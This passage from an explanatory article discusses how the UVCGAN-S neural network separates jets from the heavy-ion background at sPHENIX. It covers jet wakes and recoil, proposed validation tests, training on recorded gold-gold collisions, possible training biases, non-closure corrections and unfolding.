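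The size of the wake is still uncertain. The CMS Collaboration compared its data with two models that include a wake. HYBRID, which treats the plasma as a strongly interacting fluid, predicted too large a shortage of 1 to 2 GeV particles. CoLBT-hydro, which combines the LBT model with a simulation of the plasma's flow, came closer to the data, although its predictions covered a narrower range of central collisions. The CMS jets were much more energetic than those used to test UVCGAN-S, so the measurement does not determine the size of the wake at RHIC.

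### Which output should contain the wake?

UVCGAN-S has one output for the jet and one for the background, but a wake has features of both. Its particles look like background because it consists of plasma, though it would not exist without the jet. Milhano and Zapp define the background as everything unrelated to the jet and conclude that subtraction should not remove the plasma's response.

This definition is hard to apply to individual particles. Suppose a plasma particle has 0.5 GeV, and a jet particle hits it and gives it another 0.8 GeV in the same direction. The detector registers 1.3 GeV. The first 0.5 GeV counts as background because it would have been there anyway, and the other 0.8 GeV belongs to the response. The difficulty remains even in JEWEL, where recoil particles combine with jet particles to form hadrons. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zapp state that it is impossible to assign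 a given hadron to one or the other.

If the shortage of particles counts as part of the jet, the jet's contribution to some towers is negative. The jet output has almost no room for negative energy, because the images use the scale log(raw + 0.1), on which no tower can go below −0.1 GeV. The shortage would have to appear as a reduced background instead, so a physicist studying the whole wake with UVCGAN-S would have to examine both the jet and background outputs.

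None of the training images contains a wake, because the jets and backgrounds come from separate simulations. The extra particles in a wake are soft and spread out, so the splitter would probably put many of them in the background, though nobody has measured what fraction.

Losing these particles would remove some of the best-known signs of quenching. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zapp found that JEWEL needs recoil to reproduce three features of LHC data: the extra soft particles in jets, the extra energy far from the axis, and much of the increase in uneven splits, where the momentum sharing fraction is low. The narrowing of a jet's core lowers its mass and girth, while recoil raises them, so the two effects partly cancel. The ALICE Collaboration measured largely the same jet mass in lead-lead collisions as in proton-proton collisions. If a network removed the recoil but kept the narrow core,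 jets would seem lighter than they are, and a physicist might mistake the difference for an effect of the plasma.

Omitting recoil affects some of the published tests more than others. According to *Medium Recoils and background subtraction in JEWEL* (2016), JEWEL without recoil is sufficient for a jet's momentum and axis, but recoil is "imperative" for measures such as mass. But that advice concerns JEWEL's own predictions. A network that mistakes recoil for background can still get the momentum wrong, as Li and colleagues' supervised network did. The position test is the least affected, because the strongest particles largely determine the jet's axis.

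### Tests that would go further

The most direct next step would be to repeat the test using JEWEL with recoil. This requires some care, because a HIJING background already represents the whole plasma. Adding a recoil particle with 1.3 GeV, for example, would double-count the 0.5 GeV it had before the jet struck it.

Milhano and Zapp developed a way to remove that original momentum. It works like constituent subtraction with a maximum distance of 0.5, but uses the plasma particles' momenta before the collision instead of ghosts. It leaves a list of particles inside the jet that GEANT4 could process. An earlier method corrected only finished jets, so it wouldn't work here because the detector simulation needs individual particles. Milhano and Zapp demonstrated the newer method with JEWEL 2.3.0, the version that Go and colleagues used. Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli have also trained DeepSub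 on JEWEL jets with recoil, so such samples are practical to produce.

JEWEL makes an extreme assumption about recoil, that the recoil particles never hit anything else in the plasma. Fluid models often make the opposite assumption, that the plasma immediately absorbs the energy a jet loses. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zapp expect the truth to lie in between, so testing both kinds of model would cover a range of plausible wakes. HYBRID and CoLBT-hydro are good candidates because physicists can already compare them with the CMS measurement. HYBRID can also run without the wake, which would show how much the wake changes the extracted jets.

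A simpler test would not need a model of the plasma at all. Physicists could add a known amount of soft energy around a PYTHIA jet, for example 1, 2 or 4 GeV within a distance of 0.5, and measure

fraction kept = (extracted pT with the added energy − extracted pT without it) / added pT.

A result of 0.9 would mean that the network preserves most of a wake of that shape, while 0.2 would mean that it treats most of the wake as background. Repeating the test with the energy closer to or farther from the axis would show where the separation begins to fail.

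The jets should also vary more in hardness. The training jets come from scatterings above 30 GeV, but quenched jets that reach the detector with 15 or 20 GeV can come from scatterings below that threshold as well as from harder ones whose jets lost a lot of energy. A test could use JEWEL jets generated with several scattering thresholds and check each range of pT separately. It could also vary the plasma's initial temperature, which affects how strongly JEWEL quenches the jets. Milhano and Zapp used 485 MeV and 590 MeV for two collision energies at the LHC, while Go and colleagues tested only the default settings.

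Finally, the team could simulate a complete measurement of R_AA, as Stewart and Putschke did for supervised networks. Their quenched jets had no recoil either, yet most of the networks were clearly biased. Doing the same with UVCGAN-S would show whether a momentum scale "comparable" to that of the older methods is good enough for measuring R_AA.

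## Using the method on real collisions

As of August 2026, sPHENIX was still using conventional background subtraction to measure jets in recorded collisions. *Hunting QGP across system-size landscape* (Park, 2026) lists eight jet and photon results from the experiment, and none of the three that involve colliding nuclei uses UVCGAN-S. *Jets at sPHENIX* (Go, 2026) lists the gold-gold measurements still to come, including R_AA, jets opposite a photon, and internal structure such as jet mass and the Soft Drop measures. UVCGAN-S should improve these kinds of measurement, but Go's overview does not mention it. Li describes training on real sPHENIX data as a "path", which suggests it is still a plan.

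The data exist. By the end of RHIC's last run, sPHENIX had collected 300 petabytes, two thirds of everything RHIC recorded in 25 years.

### A test on existing data

The simplest way to use UVCGAN-S on recorded collisions is to keep training it on simulation and apply the trained network to real images, as the ALICE Collaboration did with its supervised network. The correct answers for real collisions are unknown, but sPHENIX's measurement of jet pairs in gold-gold collisions suggests a way to check the result without them.

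For that measurement, the collaboration selected about 650 million collisions from 2024. It looked for a leading jet of 30 to 43.2 GeV and a second jet of at least 10.1 GeV on the opposite side, and calculated

x_J = pT of the second jet / pT of the leading jet.

In central collisions the jet pairs were less balanced than in proton-proton collisions, as expected if the two jets lose different amounts of energy in the plasma. Go compared the result with four versions of the HYBRID model, some with a wake and some without, and the data were consistent with all of them.

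Fake jets complicate the search for the second jet. A real partner usually leaves nearly opposite the leading jet, at an azimuthal distance close to π, while a fake can appear at almost any angle. The collaboration therefore counted second jets at distances between 0.8 and 2.5, where real partners are rare, and used this count to estimate the number of fakes among the opposite pairs. Fakes can also displace real partners by being stronger. For the weakest second jets in the most central collisions, a stronger, unrelated jet replaced about half of the real partners.

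Nobody has published a test of UVCGAN-S on the same collisions. In such a test, a lower count at intermediate angles would be evidence that the network produces fewer fake jets in real data. The number of opposite pairs left after the fake-jet correction would show whether it also removes real jets.

### Two ways to train on recorded collisions

Go and colleagues also propose two ways to train the network on recorded data. Both take the jet images from proton-proton collisions and the background images from minimum-bias gold-gold collisions, which the detector records without requiring a jet. The two methods differ in their mixed images.

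| | Embedded jets | Real gold-gold jets |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed images | Proton-proton jets added to gold-gold backgrounds | Gold-gold collisions that contain a jet |
| Correct split known? | Yes | No |
| Quenched jets in the training? | No | Yes |

The team has not published a comparison of the two, so the arguments in the next two subsections are inferences from the training losses.

### Embedding proton-proton jets in real backgrounds

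With embedded jets, the network would learn from the actual detector and background, which would remove the dependence on HIJING. Go and colleagues expect it to pick up effects that are hard to simulate, such as electronic noise and real background fluctuations.

The network would still depend on ordinary jets, but they would be real ones instead of jets simulated by PYTHIA.

The team would also know the correct split of every mixed image, which would give them the matched pairs that Haake and Loizides proposed for supervised training. A network such as DeepSub could train on these pairs, so UVCGAN-S would no longer have the advantage of not needing them. Its remaining advantage would be its discriminators, which may help it keep soft fragments of the jet. Training both networks on the same embedded images would show how much the discriminators help.

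The team could also set aside some of the embedded images, for which the correct answers are known, and measure how well the trained network separates them. This would be the first test of its accuracy in which both the background and the detector were real.

### Training on real gold-gold jets

Go's seminar slides present the other version, with real gold-gold jets in the mixed images, under the heading "Even More Realistic and No Bias". The mixed images would be more realistic, since they would include quenching, wakes and every other connection between a jet and its surroundings. But this training could introduce a bias in two ways.

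One comes from the discriminator D_A1, which compares the extracted jets with proton-proton jets. Suppose quenched jets have 3 GeV of soft energy between 0.3 and 0.5 from the axis, where ordinary jets have only 1 GeV. If the splitter moves the extra 2 GeV to the background, the jet looks more ordinary and D_A1 gives it a better score. D_A0 should penalize the altered background, but it could hardly detect the change. That ring has the same area as a circle of radius 0.4, which holds about 36 GeV of background in the earlier worked example. sPHENIX measured a spread of 5.80 GeV for circles of that size, so an extra 2 GeV is well within the normal variation. D_A0 also receives only the background image, so it has no information about where the jet was.

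The other bias could come from the combiner. During training it merges proton-proton jets with backgrounds, and D_B compares the results with real gold-gold jets, so the combiner can improve its score by making the jets look quenched. If it learns to turn a 30 GeV jet into a 25 GeV one, the splitter has to learn the reverse, because the cycle loss requires it to recover the original jet. When the splitter then receives a real 25 GeV quenched jet, it may return an ordinary 30 GeV one. The combiner changes it back, so the cycle loss is low, but the extracted jets look just like proton-proton jets and the measurement no longer shows the quenching.

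This is normal behaviour for a CycleGAN, which here translates between quenched and unquenched jets. The splitter's identity loss limits the effect, but that loss also uses only unquenched jets.

Replacing the trained combiner with plain addition would force the two outputs to add up to the input, which would prevent the second bias. Soft energy could still move from one output to the other, so this change would not prevent the first bias.

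The successful test on JEWEL jets does not show whether training on quenched jets would shift the extracted jets towards PYTHIA. In that test, the network had finished training before it received any quenched jets, so no discriminator had penalized it for returning them unchanged. A better test would be to train a new network with JEWEL jets in the mixed images and PYTHIA jets in the jet collection. The team could then compare the extracted jets with the true JEWEL jets to see whether they had moved towards PYTHIA. It already has the necessary kinds of images, though it might need more JEWEL jets for training. The original training took only about 120 hours.

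### Assembling the collections

Background images should contain few jets, and minimum-bias collisions mostly meet this condition. Hanks and colleagues estimate that about one central collision in 1,000 has a jet above 20 GeV. Removing every image that seems to contain a jet could do more harm than good, because it would also remove the strongest background fluctuations. The network would then learn to treat such fluctuations as jets every time, and would produce more fake jets.

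Real gold-gold jets are harder to collect. According to Park, sPHENIX used a jet trigger, which selects promising collisions as they happen, for proton-proton and oxygen-oxygen collisions, but recorded its main gold-gold sample with a minimum-bias trigger. That sample has roughly 40 billion collisions, about 66 times as many as the jet-pair measurement, and about 4 billion of them are in the most central tenth. If one in 10,000 of those has a jet above 30 GeV, there are about 400,000 suitable images, fewer than the 633,000 simulated ones the team used. Quenching would reduce the number further. The team could lower the 30 GeV threshold to get more images, or train on half of the sample and measure the other half, so that the network did not analyze images it had trained on.

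Physicists would first have to find these jets with a conventional method, and some would be fakes. When an image contains no real jet, the splitter should produce an empty jet image, but D_A1 would reject it if every image in its collection contained a jet. The splitter would then learn to build jets out of background. Physicists could address this by adding a similar share of nearly empty images to the jet collection. A stricter selection would also help, but it could exclude many quenched jets.

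The detector also has to be in the same condition for all the images. sPHENIX recorded proton-proton and gold-gold collisions in different periods, and a discriminator could learn to recognize a period by a dead tower or a slightly different calibration. Physicists would need to mask the same towers in all the images and match the calibrations. They would also need to match the position of the collision along the beam, which typically varies by about 15 cm in the 2024 gold-gold data. For a calorimeter about a metre from the beam, that shift changes η by about 0.15, or one and a half towers. Embedding a jet by adding two recorded images also adds their noise. If both images have the same amount of noise, its spread in the sum is 41% larger than in a single real image.

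The trigger affects which proton-proton jets are available. It adds up the energy in patches of 8 by 8 towers and is more efficient for stronger jets. Weak jets that pass it are likely to be the more compact ones. The jet collection should therefore include only jets well above the threshold, or its weaker jets should come from collisions recorded without a jet requirement.

When the mixed images are real gold-gold jets, the pT distribution in the jet collection also matters. If the collection has no jets below 20 GeV but quenching has reduced some gold-gold jets to 15 GeV, D_A1 will classify the correct answer as fake and push the splitter to add 5 GeV of background. Physicists can't simply choose proton-proton jets with the same pT distribution as the gold-gold jets, because that distribution is what they want to measure. They could start from a conventional estimate of it, train the network,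 update the estimate and repeat. Embedded jets avoid this problem because the same kind of jet appears in both collections.

Training separate networks for other kinds of collision would add to the work. The jet-pair measurement divides gold-gold collisions into four centrality ranges. Training five copies of the network for each range, to see how much the results vary, would take 20 runs of 120 hours, or 100 days on the hardware the team used. The effort may not be worthwhile for oxygen-oxygen collisions. sPHENIX's *Jet production in Oxygen-Oxygen collisions at √sNN = 200 GeV* (2026) uses jets with R = 0.4, and Park puts the background under them at no more than about 3 GeV, compared with about 36 GeV in a central gold-gold collision.

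### Correcting the remaining error

Every subtraction leaves some error, and an analysis has to correct for the average of it, called the non-closure. Go and colleagues recommend measuring it on labelled simulations of both ordinary and quenched jets, separately for each quantity of interest.

In an invented example, simulated jets with a true calorimeter pT of 25 GeV are recovered at 24.5 GeV on average if they are ordinary and 23.5 GeV if they are quenched. The average response is therefore 0.98 or 0.94. A physicist who does not know how closely real jets resemble either sample could divide every recovered pT by 0.96 and assign an uncertainty of 2%. A jet recovered at 24 GeV then becomes 25.0 ± 0.5 GeV. With the steep pT distribution assumed earlier, the 2% uncertainty in pT leads to an uncertainty of about 15% in R_AA.

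Go and colleagues regard the non-closure as the best measure of the method's systematic uncertainty. In this example, though, the physicist can correct for the average non-closure of 4%. The remaining uncertainty is the difference between the two samples, which depends on which quenching models the physicist includes. The measurement would therefore still depend on simulation even if the method were trained on recorded data, because simulated quenched jets would determine the correction. This dependence would be weak if the non-closure were small for every plausible model.

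A network trained on real images might also do worse on simulated ones because they look different, which would make its non-closure seem larger than it is. Embedded proton-proton jets would help here too, because physicists could use them to measure the error for ordinary jets in real data, and use simulation only to estimate how much quenching changes the error.

The calorimeters also miss part of each jet's energy. sPHENIX's *Precise measurement of jet energy scale derived from in situ techniques* (2026) corrects the simulated response using proton-proton collisions in which a jet balances several other jets or a photon, whose energy is easier to measure. *Measurement of dijet transverse momentum imbalance and azimuthal acoplanarity in p+p collisions* (sPHENIX Collaboration, 2026) uses two methods to measure the spread of the jet pT directly in data. The methods agree, according to Park,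 and the collaboration blurs its simulated jets to match the measured spread.

The last step is unfolding. Suppose there are 1,000 weak jets and 200 strong ones, and a method puts 20% of each group in the other. It then finds 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 360 strong jets, 80% too many, and 840 weak ones. With the response matrix from simulation, a physicist can write

0.8 × weak + 0.2 × strong = 840,

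0.2 × weak + 0.8 × strong = 360,

and solve for the true numbers, 1,000 and 200. sPHENIX uses an iterative algorithm instead of solving such equations directly, because a direct solution can greatly magnify chance variations in the counts.

The result is only as good as the matrix. The table compares this method with one that misplaces half as many jets, and shows what happens if weak jets move up a quarter less often than the matrix assumes:

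| Strong jets (true number: 200) | 20% misplaced | 10% misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Before unfolding | 360 | 280 |
| Unfolded with the right matrix | 200 | 200 |
| Unfolded with the wrong matrix | 117 | 169 |

The same relative mistake in the matrix causes a 42% error with the first method but only a 16% error with the second. If the better resolution of UVCGAN-S carries over to real data, measurements should therefore be both more precise and less sensitive to errors in the simulation.

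Physicists have to fill the matrix with simulated jets that have gone through the same network and non-closure correction as the real ones, or they will correct some errors twice. They can use random cones to check whether the simulated background fluctuates as much as the real one, as sPHENIX did for the jet-pair measurement. In that analysis, sPHENIX also included an uncertainty for the calorimeters' response to quenched jets, estimated from the difference between quark and gluon jets.

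### Other detectors

Go and colleagues suggest using UVCGAN-S wherever a signal and a background overlap in an image, including in proton-proton collisions, neutrino detectors and other imaging systems in nuclear and particle physics, but these uses are only proposals so far.

Go and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Huang, Torbunov and colleagues, *Unpaired image translation to mitigate domain shift in liquid argon time projection chamber detector responses*, as a successful scientific use of UVCGAN v2, the method's predecessor. A liquid argon time projection chamber records the tracks of charged particles in a tank of liquid argon, and physicists use it to study neutrinos. Domain shift is a systematic difference between two sets of data, such as simulated and recorded images. Reducing it means changing how an image looks while keeping its content, which suits ordinary cycle consistency. The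 task does not require splitting an image in two, so this work is not evidence that UVCGAN-S can separate signals in a neutrino detector.

There is less evidence for other colliders. In a conference abstract from March 2025, Go (2025) mentions successful applications of UVCGAN to jets at both RHIC and the LHC, but gives no figures. The paper and the abstract for the Frankfurt poster a month later refer only to simulated sPHENIX data. In another abstract from that March, Go (2025) proposes the method for jets at the Electron-Ion Collider. Collisions there will have a different background, partly from the accelerator itself, so the network would need new training images.

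Any new use would need separate examples of signal and background. In a neutrino detector, physicists can record background alone while the beam is off, but they may be able to get neutrino interactions without background only from simulation.
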